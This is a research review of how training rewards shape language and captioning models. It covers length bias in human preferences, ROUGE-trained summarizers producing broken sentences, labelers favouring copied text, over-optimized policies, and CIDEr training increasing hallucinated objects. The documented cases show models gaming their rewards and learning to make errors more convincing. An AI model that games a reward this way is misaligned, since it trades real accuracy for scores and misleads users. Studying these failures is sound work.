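| The first answer | Chance that it wins |
|---|---|
| Scores 7 for accuracy instead of 3 | 73% |
| Is one standard deviation longer | 60% |
| Scores 10 for accuracy instead of 7 | 57% |
| Contains a table | 54% |
| Contains tentative hedging | 47.5% |

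Judging by the spread of lengths in the data, an answer one standard deviation longer is roughly three times as long. In the model's units, the extra length adds 0.39 to an answer's score, and a drop in accuracy from 10 to 7 subtracts 0.29. An answer with both changes therefore scores 0.10 higher than a perfectly accurate answer of the original length, and should beat it about 52.5% of the time.

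This is compatible with the 2023 result. Hosking and colleagues recorded only whether an answer contained a factual error, however small, while about 15% of the Arena answers scored 3 or less. People penalize answers that are badly wrong, but they penalize minor errors less than brevity. If newer models make fewer gross errors, more comparisons will fall at the top of the scale, where accuracy has little influence. The latest votes are from July 2025, and Fradkin and colleagues note that current models are much better than the ones in their sample.

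Longer answers were also preferred in other datasets. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed PRISM, a dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people rated answers from 1 to 100. An increase of one standard deviation in length went with a rating 5.6 points higher, and the same increase in refusal language went with a rating 2.1 points lower. Cautionary phrases made almost no difference. In *GeoArena* (2025), which tests how well models reason about geography from images, length again had a far larger coefficient than lists, headers or emphasis.

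Length and quality are hard to separate because they often rise together. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compared outputs generated at several levels of quality, the better output was also longer in 99.3% of comparisons. People chose the better output only 66.9% of the time, so length was far from decisive. The researchers also repeated comparisons with the lengths reversed, but warn that rewriting a text to a target length may also change its quality.

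Different groups of raters also weight qualities differently. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) automatically extracted the features that best explain people's choices in seven datasets. Reddit users preferred jokes and informality, which PRISM's raters disliked. Arena users tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Relabeling the harmful examples improved safety by 37% with no loss in general performance. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) similarly found that Arena votes do little to encourage less harmful answers.

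Judge models, like people, give some qualities more weight than others. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 judge models compare about 50,000 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 separate attributes, and estimated each judge's weights from its overall choices. The weights were stable for each judge but differed between judges. Gemma-4-31B weighted following instructions above correctness, while the older Gemma-3-27B weighted empathy above correctness. Replacing one judge with another can therefore change what a policy learns, even if both come from the same family.

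### Preference or oversight?

People may want accuracy to count for little, in which case a policy that follows that preference is serving them. Someone who asks for birthday party ideas loses little if one detail is wrong, and an answer that scores 7 on the rubric used by Fradkin and colleagues may contain only a minor error or an unsupported claim. Their model implies that 16% of users give accuracy no weight at all, though mistakes by the judge model may account for some of that.

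Alternatively, people may not notice errors that they would mind, like the earlier rater who could verify only a quarter of the claims. In the tone experiment, crowdworkers looking for factual errors reported them at 21% of the researchers' rate in ordinary answers and 9% in confident ones. If people who only score overall quality notice no more than that, an error they consider worth a full point would lower an ordinary answer's score by about 0.2 points on average and a confident answer's by about 0.1. A regression on the true errors can't distinguish this from people noticing every error and hardly caring, because both would produce the same low weight.

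To test directly whether people overlook false claims or just give them little weight, researchers could have them rate an answer, then mark its false claims for them and ask for a new rating. The ratings would fall sharply if people had overlooked the claims and barely change if they didn't much mind them. Hosking and colleagues did something close to this. They had crowdworkers check answers for errors and then give overall scores. For nearly every kind of error, those scores tracked the errors more closely than the scores of people who had not checked. This suggests that people overlook errors, but giving them a list of errors to check for may also influence what they think they ought to care about.

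Participants in PRISM rated in advance how much different qualities mattered to them, on a scale from 0 to 100. They gave factual, informative answers an average importance of 88.7, just below helpfulness at 89.6. They also perceived longer answers as more factual, so perhaps they were trying to reward accuracy and used length as a sign of it. Chen and colleagues found that people who said a quality was important to them favoured models that other participants perceived as strong in it. But PRISM records perceived accuracy, not whether the answers were true.

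The same distinction applies to judge models. Cao and colleagues separate perception (how a judge compares two answers on each attribute) from prioritization (how much each attribute counts). When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on most attributes, but they agreed on factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time (chance would give about 50%). Changing the weights can't fix disagreements about accuracy, because at least one judge in each is wrong about the facts.

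The evidence suggests that raters underweight accuracy more because they miss errors than because they don't care about them, at least when the errors are hard to check. Refusals, however, are easy to see, so the heavy penalty for refusing is probably a real preference. Training on that preference gives raters what they want, but rewarding errors they didn't notice can teach a model to make wrong answers more convincing.

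Some ratings may not reflect a settled preference. When Bansal and colleagues asked people to judge answers both individually and in pairs, the results conflicted in 58% of cases, counting ties. In the cases they examined, people gave denser answers higher scores but chose the more accurate answer in a direct comparison. How much weight people give to accuracy depends partly on how researchers ask the question.

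*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) recommends repeating questions, rewording them and changing their order to find out which answers are stable. In its analysis of harm ratings, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. These checks can identify people who answer almost at random, but someone who always trusts a confident tone would pass them all.

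## What happened to summaries?

For years, summarization researchers used ROUGE as their overall rating. ROUGE-1 counts the words that a summary shares with a reference summary, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Each version has a precision (the share of the summary that matches) and a recall (the share of the reference that matches), which researchers often combine into one number:

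F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference for the library notice is "The library closes for roof repairs from 3 to 14 March. Borrowers can return books until 21 March." If a model writes "The library closes for roof repairs", it matches 6 of the 18 reference words and includes no others, so its ROUGE-L is 0.50. If it adds "To March. Books until. March.", it matches 11 words and its score rises to 0.76, although the addition is gibberish.

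### Training on ROUGE

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, first used supervised learning to train a model to predict each next word of the reference summaries for CNN and Daily Mail articles. They then trained it further with reinforcement learning, using ROUGE-L as the reward. For each article, the model wrote one summary by sampling and another by always taking the likeliest next word. Training made the sampled summary more likely if it had the higher ROUGE-L score and less likely if it had the lower score.

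Human evaluators then rated summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10 on readability (how well written the summary was) and relevance (how well it captured the important parts of the article). These correspond roughly to fluency and completeness. Five people rated each summary, without knowing which model had written it.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
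| Supervised | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both together | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model with the best ROUGE scores wrote the worst summaries. Its most common fault was a string of short, broken sentences at the end. For instance, its summary of a Formula 1 report included "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." before trailing off into stray words and full stops. That summary scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, while the supervised model's summary of the same report scored 41.58. When Paulus and colleagues used ROUGE-2 as the reward, summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly. Captioning models trained on overlap metrics developed similar faults.

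The fall in relevance is more surprising, because ROUGE is supposed to measure content. One likely reason is that a fragment such as "Lewis Hamilton has" can match words in the reference summary without reporting anything. Evaluators may also have marked down the content because the writing annoyed them. Crowdworkers in a study by Hosking and colleagues similarly found extra errors in answers they disliked.

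The remedy was to put fluency back into the objective. The third model in the table minimized a mixture of the two losses:

loss = γ × reinforcement loss + (1 − γ) × supervised loss

The supervised part trains the model to predict the words of real summaries, which discourages broken sentences. Paulus and colleagues set γ to 0.9984. Because γ also has to compensate for the different scales of the two losses, this value doesn't by itself show that the supervised part had little influence. The mixture scored 1.29 points lower on ROUGE-1 and 2.86 points higher on readability than reinforcement learning alone.

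Its lead over the supervised model is only about 0.3 points on each human score. In *Improving Abstraction in Text Summarization* (Kryściński, Xiong and colleagues, 2018), five people rated 100 summaries on the same scales, with 95% margins of nearly 0.2 points either way. By that standard, the lead is barely larger than the margin of error, while the drop in readability under the pure ROUGE reward far exceeds it.

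The mixture did not fix everything. Its summary of the Formula 1 report reads smoothly but describes the driver Jenson Button as "his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain". In the article, the teammates are Lewis Hamilton and Nico Rosberg, and the 11 races are those since the two collided. The evaluators did not score accuracy separately, so the results can't show how common such errors were.

The ROUGE reward also made models copy more from the article. Kryściński and colleagues measured the share of three-word sequences in each summary that didn't occur in the article. In one of their models, reinforcement learning on ROUGE raised ROUGE-1 from 39.43 to 41.06 but cut this share from 26.1% to 19.8%. When they added a reward for new wording, with a weight of 0.1 against 0.9 for ROUGE, the share rose to 37.3% and ROUGE-1 fell only slightly, to 40.72. Within each type of model, versions with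 higher ROUGE had less new wording, so they drew a Pareto frontier for each type and looked for the model with the best combinations of the two.

Rewarding new wording is risky because false phrases can count as new, just as good paraphrases do. Inserting random words also raises a score for new wording. Evaluators gave the final model 6.35 for readability, a little below the 6.76 and 6.79 of two earlier models that copied much more.

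### Labelers who preferred copies

Replacing ROUGE with human judgment removed the broken sentences but made the copying far worse. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to summarize Reddit posts and news articles, using 60,000 human judgments for each task. In each judgment, a labeler picked the best of four summaries. The researchers kept collecting judgments during training and regularly retrained the reward model on them.

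Labelers preferred the trained model's summaries to the human-written references for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. Ziegler and colleagues found these results worrying. The model copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news. It had learned some skill in choosing what to copy. It began 77.6% of its news summaries with the article's first three words, but only 1.4% when the article opened with a preamble such as "Winner:". Still, labelers slightly preferred summaries made by copying the first three sentences, choosing them over the model's for 55% of Reddit posts and 60% of news articles.

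The researchers also checked 30 summaries from each model on each task, counting a summary as accurate only if the source supported all of its statements.

| Training | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
|---|---|---|
| None for summarization | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Supervised | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Supervised, then labelers' choices | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Labelers' choices only | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

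Accuracy rose sharply while paraphrase almost disappeared. The samples are small and the researchers knew what they were looking for, but on Reddit the gap between 8 and 26 is too wide to be chance. The models that paraphrased often introduced errors by swapping names or merging sentences. The model with both kinds of training copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on Reddit and 30% on news, and it had the best ROUGE scores of the trained models. Labelers still preferred the copying model to it in 80% of cases on Reddit and 74% on news.

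Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations for the copying. The first is that they instructed labelers to penalize inaccuracy and redundancy but didn't mention copying. The untrained model sometimes copied, and because its copied summaries were accurate, the reward reinforced them. This doesn't explain why labelers also preferred copied sentences to the references. The researchers suspect that some labelers used copying as a quick test of accuracy, because finding a sentence in the source takes much less time than checking a paraphrase. Judgments went into training continuously, so a careless labeler's choices could reach the reward model before anyone noticed. On the Reddit task, labelers agreed with the researchers 46% of the time, compared with about 60% agreement among the researchers and 25% expected by chance.

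Later evidence suggests that the labelers' preference was better justified on news than on Reddit. Stiennon and colleagues investigated why their labelers also preferred an article's first three sentences to its reference summary. They examined the 20 of 143 comparisons in which the opening sentences scored at least three points higher on a seven-point scale. In 13 of these, the reference left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article. The references were "highlights" from news websites, written for people who had already seen the headline, so it was reasonable to mark them down.

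Reddit is different because posts often begin with background and get to the problem later. The labelers in 2019 preferred the first three sentences of a post to its author's own summary 97% of the time, but better-trained labelers in 2020 gave copied openings poor scores. The 2019 labelers were probably taking a shortcut, though with models this weak, it led them to choose the accurate summaries.

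### When every quality improved

Stiennon and colleagues tried to fix the labeling. They sent out comparisons in large batches, which left time for quality checks, and they answered labelers' questions in a shared chat room. Before comparing two summaries, labelers wrote what they understood from each one without seeing the post. This exposed ambiguities that a reader of the post might miss. On a test set, labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%).

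The resulting models beat the supervised ones on every quality that labelers scored. Labelers gave the larger model's summaries a perfect overall score 45% of the time, against 20% for the supervised model and 23% for the human references. This time the gains didn't come from copying. In the larger trained model's summaries, 46.0% of word pairs occurred in the post in the same order, compared with 48.9% for its supervised counterpart.

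Better labels may not be the only reason for that. The 2020 models began reinforcement learning from a supervised summarizer, and the 2019 model that did the same had also copied much less. But that 2019 model was accurate in only 11 of 30 Reddit summaries, so the supervised starting point can't explain the gain in accuracy. The 2020 models were also larger, with up to 6.7 billion parameters compared with 774 million, and no experiment separated the effect of size from that of the labels.

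Completeness improved most and was also the quality that most closely tracked the overall score across models. Fluency was high for every model, so it could explain little of the difference in their overall scores. The trained models wrote longer summaries, within a limit of 48 tokens, and a longer summary can cover more.

To find out how much length mattered, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a model of the labelers' choices. In it, the log-odds that a labeler prefers summary A to summary B are

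(quality of A's policy − quality of B's policy) + k × log(length of A / length of B)

where k is the strength of the preference for length. If the lengths are equal, the last term is zero and only the difference between the policies remains. With this adjustment, the larger model's win rate against the references fell by about five points, to about 65%. Length explained about a third of its advantage over the supervised model.

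The adjustment applies to overall preference, so it doesn't measure how much of the gain in completeness came from extra words. The gain in accuracy is easier to trust, because a longer summary has more chances to contain an error.

The reward model favored longer summaries more than people did. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers improve existing summaries with small edits, then had other labelers and the reward model compare the versions. When the edit made the summary longer, the larger reward model preferred it 89.2% of the time and people 88.6%. When the edit made it shorter, people still preferred it 76.2% of the time, but the reward model did so only 66.0% of the time (the paper's main text gives 62.6%). A policy trained on this reward would therefore be rewarded too little for cutting unnecessary words. This is an early case of the length bias that Singhal and colleagues later measured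 in RLHF more generally.

Artificial tests revealed smaller faults in the reward models. The larger model scored a post's title above the same title written twice only 58.4% of the time. The smaller one usually scored a reference summary higher when "What should I do?" was added to the end, even for posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. But when a summary was altered to reverse the roles of the people in it, both models scored the correct version higher over 90% of the time.

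### Too much optimization

A policy can exploit such faults if training moves it far enough from its starting point. The main result for the larger model came from a policy with a KL divergence of 14 from its supervised starting point. In the experiment with progressively weaker KL penalties, labelers' approval rose and then fell. One policy in that experiment reached a divergence of 250, and Stiennon and colleagues published samples from it. Its summary of a post about a broken fridge began, "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" Most of the published samples contained the same misspellings, abuse and pleas for help, whatever the post was about.

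The fluency of these summaries had plainly collapsed, but Stiennon and colleagues remark that the text still conveys the rough gist. Labelers in this experiment only chose between summaries, so it isn't known which quality began to fall first, or whether accuracy was already declining while the overall preference still rose.

The researchers generated many summaries from a supervised model and kept the one that ROUGE or a reward model scored highest, a simple form of optimization known as best-of-N sampling. The KL divergence from the supervised model is log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 6.6 for the largest N they tried, 2,048. As N grew, the quality of the summaries ROUGE chose peaked sooner than with any of the reward models, and at a much lower level.

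### Separate scores since 2024

Modern language models rarely write broken sentences, so recent work on summaries focuses on accuracy, completeness and conciseness. *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback* (Song, Yun and colleagues, 2024) defines accuracy as the percentage of a summary's sentences without factual errors, completeness as the percentage of the source's key facts that the summary covers, and conciseness as the percentage of the summary's sentences that contain a key fact.

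They collected summaries from 13 models and had judge models score them using four methods. For each scoring method, they paired high-scoring summaries with lower-scoring ones and used the pairs to train Llama 3 8B, a small open model, with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO makes the higher-scoring summary in each pair more likely without first fitting a reward model. Human evaluators then checked 70 summaries from each trained model.

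| Feedback used for training | Accuracy | Completeness | Conciseness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.902 | 0.636 | 0.784 | 0.774 |
| One overall score, weak judge | 0.868 | 0.669 | 0.826 | 0.787 |
| One overall score, strong judge | 0.947 | 0.675 | 0.840 | 0.820 |
| Three scores from 1 to 5, strong judge | 0.925 | 0.664 | 0.869 | 0.819 |
| Sentence and key-fact checks, strong judge | 0.980 | 0.697 | 0.959 | 0.879 |

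With the weak judge's overall score, the average rose while accuracy fell by 0.034 on 70 summaries. That drop could be chance, but an automatic evaluation of 1,400 documents found a similar one, from 0.864 to 0.836. The average also fell slightly in that evaluation, so whether the average improved depends on the evaluator.

Splitting the strong judge's rating into three scores made no difference to the average, but checking individual sentences and facts helped. Song and colleagues attribute this to the pairs of summaries used for training. The cruder scores almost always ranked modern language models' summaries above those of older systems, so Llama mostly learned from the pairs to write like a modern language model, which it already did. The detailed checks found many faults in the modern summaries and some good summaries among the older ones. The researchers still averaged the three scores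 before choosing pairs, so the most successful model in the table also trained on a single number, but all three qualities rose because that number came from better measurements.

A good measurement didn't protect accuracy under every algorithm. The same team also tried KTO, which learns from summaries marked individually as good or bad instead of from pairs. These are the automatic scores:

| Algorithm, same feedback | Accuracy | Completeness | Conciseness | Average |
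|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.864 | 0.583 | 0.450 | 0.632 |
| DPO | 0.931 | 0.614 | 0.659 | 0.735 |
| KTO | 0.809 | 0.593 | 0.788 | 0.730 |

The averages for DPO and KTO are almost identical, but about one sentence in five from the KTO model contained an error, compared with one in 14 from the DPO model. Song and colleagues suggest that methods like KTO concentrate on whichever quality is weakest at the start, which here was conciseness. That is a guess from one comparison, and people didn't evaluate the KTO summaries.

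Training on accuracy, completeness or conciseness alone confirmed that improving one can lower another. When the team chose pairs by conciseness, conciseness rose by 0.442 and completeness fell by 0.090. Choosing by completeness raised it by 0.057 and slightly lowered accuracy and conciseness. Choosing by accuracy lowered completeness by only 0.006 and raised conciseness by 0.236.

Liu, Ding and Henao (2026) explain in *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* that completeness and conciseness conflict because a summary has limited space. They evaluate summaries with the harmonic mean of the two scores, which distinguishes between summaries with equal totals. A summary with 0.9 for completeness and 0.1 for conciseness gets 0.18, while one with 0.5 for each gets 0.50. During training they also use the ratio between the scores, so that users can ask the same model for a fuller, shorter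 or balanced summary. They report overall quality comparable to the best summarizers, with accuracy maintained. The trade-off remains, but users can decide how much weight to give each quality instead of relying on a labeler's choice.

The qualities can also conflict when a model corrects a finished summary. If one phrase in a sentence is wrong, deleting the whole sentence fixes the error but may lose a key fact. In *ReFeed*, Yun, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to revise summaries using feedback on accuracy, completeness and conciseness together. They kept only training examples in which the revision improved all three. In their experiments, handling the feedback together and reconsidering edits that improved one quality but harmed another were crucial to reducing the trade-offs.

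### Newer rewards, familiar failures

Rewarding only completeness still causes problems. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that wrote critiques of answers and earned a reward for covering the points in human critiques. It learned to write too many critiques, so its training reward rose while its benchmark results got worse. When the researchers switched to a measure that combined precision with recall, the model eventually began to repeat critiques, and they had to tell the judge to check for repetition.

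*SUMONE* (2026) trains a model to summarize an AI agent's history so that hidden parts of the history can be reconstructed from the summary. Its reward balances competing qualities from the start. A judge model scores each reconstruction for precision and recall, and the reward is the sum of the two scores minus a penalty for length.

Other recent systems reward a summary for its usefulness in a later task. In *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026), a model summarized its own reasoning and earned a reward if the summary preserved the way the reasoning continued. All four quality metrics improved, although the reward did not measure summary quality. *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (2026) also reports that summaries for content moderation stayed accurate and fluent when training used only a reward for correct moderation decisions and a KL penalty.

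A task may not need everything that a good summary should contain. In *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model summarized several sources of information about each user. One version of the reward depended on how confidently another model could predict the right label from the summary. The reward rose in training, but the summaries focused on the user's activities and included little from the other sources, because a few decisive details were enough for a confident prediction.

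Researchers found that loss of completeness by reading the summaries. In *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025), two researchers read 200 summaries to see whether their model was overusing the topic words that earned it a reward. They found no such pattern and thought a length penalty had helped prevent it. Checks like this can rule out a suspected fault but may miss one that nobody thought to look for.

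*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) automates the search for flaws that a reward model favours. During training, a language model compares high-scoring and low-scoring answers to the same prompt and lists serious flaws that only the high-scoring ones share. Each flaw becomes a new penalty, worded so that a judge can check for it in a single answer. The language model is instructed to return an empty list rather than penalize genuine quality. The method depends on the language model recognizing the flaws, so it would miss false claims that the language model fails to spot and the reward model scores highly.

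## What happened to image captions?

Image captioning developed much as summarization did. Researchers first trained models to imitate human captions, then used reinforcement learning to raise an automatic metric, and have recently begun to use judge models' scores as rewards. Captions have one advantage for evaluating qualities separately, because researchers can measure part of a caption's accuracy by checking whether the objects it names, such as a bench, are on a list of the objects in the picture.

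Most of the experiments use COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. Each photograph has about five captions written by people, and annotators have marked which of 80 kinds of object it shows.

### How the metrics and the training work

CIDEr, a metric designed for captions, measures how closely a caption's word sequences match those of the human captions. For each length n from one to four words, it counts every sequence in the caption and multiplies each count by a weight, which is larger for sequences that are rare in the dataset. "Zebra" therefore counts for much more than "a". If c is the resulting list of numbers for the caption and r is the list for a human caption, the formula given by Wang and Chan (2019), in *Describing like Humans*, is

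CIDErₙ = (c · r) / (|c| × |r|)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists. Dividing by |c|, the square root of the sum of c's squared entries, keeps a caption from scoring higher just because it is longer. CIDEr averages the results for the four lengths. Papers usually multiply this average by 1,000, so scores can exceed 100.

SPICE compares the meanings of captions and ignores word order. A parser turns each caption into a scene graph, which lists the objects, their attributes and the relations between them. For "A red bus on a street", the graph lists the objects "bus" and "street", the attribute "red" and the relation "on". SPICE merges the human captions into a single graph and calculates an F1 score from the matches between that graph and the generated caption's graph (Luo and Shakhnarovich, 2020, *Analysis of diversity-accuracy tradeoff in image captioning*).

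Neither SPICE nor CIDEr uses the image. Wang and Chan scored several variations against the caption "a group of people are playing football on a grass covered field". On a scale from 0 to 1, SPICE gave 0.133 to "some guys are playing football on a grassy ground", which means the same thing, and 0.429 to "a group of people are watching TV". CIDEr ranked the two correctly, at 0.441 and 0.072. It works fairly well on captions that are entirely wrong, but less well on captions that are right except for one object.

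The usual way to train on such a metric is self-critical training, the method that Paulus and colleagues used to train their summarizer on ROUGE. For each caption that the model writes, training changes the model's parameters by an amount proportional to

(R(caption) − b) × ∇ log P(caption | image)

R is the metric's score. The last factor is the direction of change that makes this caption more likely. The baseline b is often the score of the caption the model writes when it always picks the most likely next word.

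### Captions without grammar

Because SPICE compares only scene graphs, a caption can score well without being good English. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2016) trained a model on SPICE alone in *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr*. For a photograph of a fire engine, it produced a rambling caption that included "with a bus on the street with a bus on the street". Repeating a phrase adds nothing to the scene graph, so it doesn't lower the score, and every new phrase is another chance to match something.

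SPICE had looked like the safest metric to train on because it agreed with human ratings better than older metrics did. Liu and colleagues explain the failure by noting that a metric should give high scores to captions people like, and only to those. SPICE met the first requirement but also gave high scores to captions people disliked. Studies of existing captions could easily miss this, because few captioning models of the time repeated phrases in a loop unless they were trained on a metric that rewarded it.

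They then tried two mixtures. One combined BLEU, CIDEr, METEOR (another word-matching metric) and ROUGE, the four standard COCO metrics of the time. The other, SPIDEr, gave equal weight to SPICE and CIDEr, so that CIDEr would protect fluency. The model trained on the four standard metrics beat the SPIDEr model on all of them. Three raters then judged each model's captions for 492 images as bad, okay, good or excellent. The SPIDEr model had about four percentage points more captions that were at least okay, a difference unlikely to be chance (p = 0.014).

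Training on metrics still helped overall. Raters judged only 38% of captions from the model trained only to imitate human captions to be at least okay, compared with 87% of captions written by people. Both metric-trained models did significantly better than the imitation model. But the raters gave each caption a single grade, and their instructions defined a bad caption as one that missed the main subject or contained obvious hallucinations, so the grades don't show whether accuracy, completeness or both improved.

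Fluency broke down again when researchers used a reward that depends on the image. CLIP is a model trained on hundreds of millions of images and texts from the web to match texts to images. *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (Cho, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) used CLIP's similarity score as the reward to get more detailed captions, because human captions in public datasets often mention only the most prominent objects. One caption from the resulting model, for a picture of an airport, ended "outside a terminal window motion position area motionn".

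The broken captions were still informative. A search model given only these captions ranked the right photograph first 42.5% of the time, compared with 21.8% for captions from the imitation-trained model and 29.5% for human captions. The captions were also more complete, including more of the background details that annotators had listed. Their fluency collapsed because CLIP was trained to match texts with images, which did not require distinguishing good grammar from bad.

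Cho and colleagues fixed the grammar by adding a second reward. They damaged human-written captions by repeating, removing, inserting, swapping or shuffling words, then trained a small network on top of CLIP's text features to estimate the probability g that a caption was undamaged. The new reward was 2 × CLIP score + g.

| Training | CIDEr | Right photograph found first | Background details included |
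|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 110.3 | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| CIDEr reward | 124.9 | 20.9% | 13.1% |
| CLIP reward | 11.2 | 42.5% | 20.8% |
| CLIP and grammar rewards | 71.0 | 35.8% | 21.8% |

With the grammar reward, the captions lost some of their distinctiveness but kept the background details. In a comparison on 50 images, people preferred these captions 51.0% of the time and the CIDEr-trained model's captions 30.8% of the time, with the rest tied. The margin over the imitation-trained model was narrower, at 49.0% to 41.8%. Judged by CIDEr alone, the captions people liked best would have ranked well below both alternatives. None of the tests counted invented details, so it isn't clear whether accuracy changed.

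Moratelli, Cornia and colleagues (2024) measured the repetition in *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model*. One of their models repeated an average of 11.8 words per caption when trained with a CLIP reward, compared with 1.4 with a CIDEr reward. Some repetition is normal, because captions reuse words such as "a". They collected the faulty captions that such training produces and trained CLIP to score them as mismatches. Training on this corrected reward reduced the average to 2.7.

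### Invented objects

Captions trained on CIDEr read well, and for a while the rising scores looked like plain progress. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, checked whether the objects in the captions were really there. Their measure, CHAIR, has two versions:

CHAIRᵢ = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIRₛ = captions with a hallucinated object / all captions

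In one example from the paper, a model wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" for a photograph that shows no bench. One of the three objects mentioned (a person, a phone and a bench) is hallucinated, so CHAIRᵢ is 1/3, and the caption as a whole counts as hallucinated. Its CIDEr score was 87. Another model's caption, "A woman is talking on a cell phone", was accurate but scored 54.

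A program does the counting by converting words to COCO's 80 categories with a list of synonyms ("player" becomes "person"), then looking for each object in both the annotators' labels and the human captions. Rohrbach and colleagues found that it needed both, because people leave objects out of captions and the labels don't cover every kind of table. CHAIR doesn't check colours, actions or objects outside the 80 categories. It also doesn't penalise omissions, so a caption that mentions only one object gets a perfect score if that object is in the image.

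Rohrbach and colleagues compared five models before and after self-critical training on CIDEr. The change was clearest in TopDown. Its CIDEr score rose from 107.6 to 117.2, and its SPICE and METEOR scores rose slightly. But the share of its captions with a hallucinated object also rose, from 8.4% to 13.6%, or about 260 more captions across the 5,000 test images.

Two later papers repeated the comparison with other models. *Let there be a clock on the beach* (Biten, Gomez and Karatzas, 2021) tested two captioning models, each with and without a list of detected objects as extra input. *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2022) tested larger models already trained on millions of images and texts.

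| Study | Model | CIDEr | Captions with a hallucinated object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rohrbach and colleagues | LRCN | 90.8 → 93.0 | 17.7% → 17.7% |
| | FC | 95.8 → 103.9 | 15.4% → 14.4% |
| | Att2In | 102.0 → 106.7 | 10.8% → 12.2% |
| | TopDown | 107.6 → 117.2 | 8.4% → 13.6% |
| | TopDown-BB | 113.7 → 120.6 | 8.3% → 10.4% |
| Biten and colleagues | UpDown | 108.4 → 121.5 | 10.1% → 11.9% |
| | UpDown with object list | 112.7 → 124.7 | 6.4% → 5.9% |
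| | AoA | 111.0 → 127.2 | 9.1% → 9.6% |
| | AoA with object list | 110.0 → 119.6 | 7.1% → 7.8% |
| Dai and colleagues | OSCAR Base | 117.6 → 134.2 | 13.0% → 13.5% |
| | VinVL Base | 129.3 → 140.4 | 10.0% → 10.9% |
| | VinVL Large | 130.8 → 140.9 | 10.5% → 10.6% |
| | OFA Large | 140.5 → 149.5 | 8.9% → 8.1% |

CIDEr rose in all 13 cases, while hallucination rose in nine, fell in three and stayed the same in one. With 5,000 test images, a difference of about one percentage point could be due to chance, so only four of the increases in hallucination are clear (Att2In, TopDown, TopDown-BB and UpDown), and none of the decreases are. The safest reading is that CIDEr training often made captions less accurate and never clearly made them more accurate, despite large gains in CIDEr.

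One of the four clear cases, Att2In, depends on how the model chooses its words. Rohrbach and colleagues used beam search, which keeps the five most promising partial captions at each step. When the trained Att2In kept only one, 10.8% of its captions contained a hallucinated object, the same as before training. But Biten and colleagues didn't use beam search, and their UpDown model still got worse, so beam search can't be the whole cause.

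The harm was greater when Dai and colleagues tested two of their models on photographs of objects that the COCO captions don't cover. CIDEr training raised VinVL Base's hallucination rate from 21.2% to 32.1% on these images. OFA Large, which seemed to improve on COCO, went from 10.2% to 12.4%. Both models' CIDEr scores also rose. In one example, VinVL's caption for a bin with a face painted on it was correct before the training, but afterwards described the bin as having "a picture of a dog on it".

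A metric can also fall while accuracy improves. Rohrbach and colleagues examined a model trained to write captions that a second network couldn't distinguish from human ones. Its CIDEr score was much lower than that of its imitation-trained counterpart (79.3 versus 100.4), but it hallucinated in fewer captions (8.2% versus 10.7%). In an earlier evaluation, people had found the two models' captions about equally good.

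### Why guessing paid

Rohrbach and colleagues suggest that CIDEr doesn't penalize invented objects enough. A simplified version of the metric, which counts only single words and weights them equally, shows how small the penalty is. If a human caption has five important words and the model's caption has three of these and no others, the similarity is 3 / √(3 × 5) = 0.775.

Now suppose the model adds a fourth word. The similarity rises to 4 / √(4 × 5) = 0.894 if the human caption contains the word and falls to 3 / √(4 × 5) = 0.671 if it doesn't. The possible gain (0.120) is larger than the possible loss (0.104), so adding a word raises the expected score even if such guesses are wrong half the time. The word only needs more than a 46% chance of matching.

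The penalty is also the same for every unmatched word, whether the word is false or describes something the human caption left out. A real bench that nobody mentioned lowers the reward as much as an imaginary one. The reward trains the model to mention whatever people usually mention when describing such scenes.

The errors fit this explanation. In nearly every model that Rohrbach and colleagues tested, the most commonly invented object was a dining table, often after the word "sitting" or "top". Models also added surfboards to beaches and laptops to pictures of cats. Invented objects tended to come late in the sentence, around the sixth word of nine, which suggests that the earlier words had prompted them. Most of these patterns also appeared in models trained only to imitate human captions, so CIDEr training probably strengthened an existing tendency.

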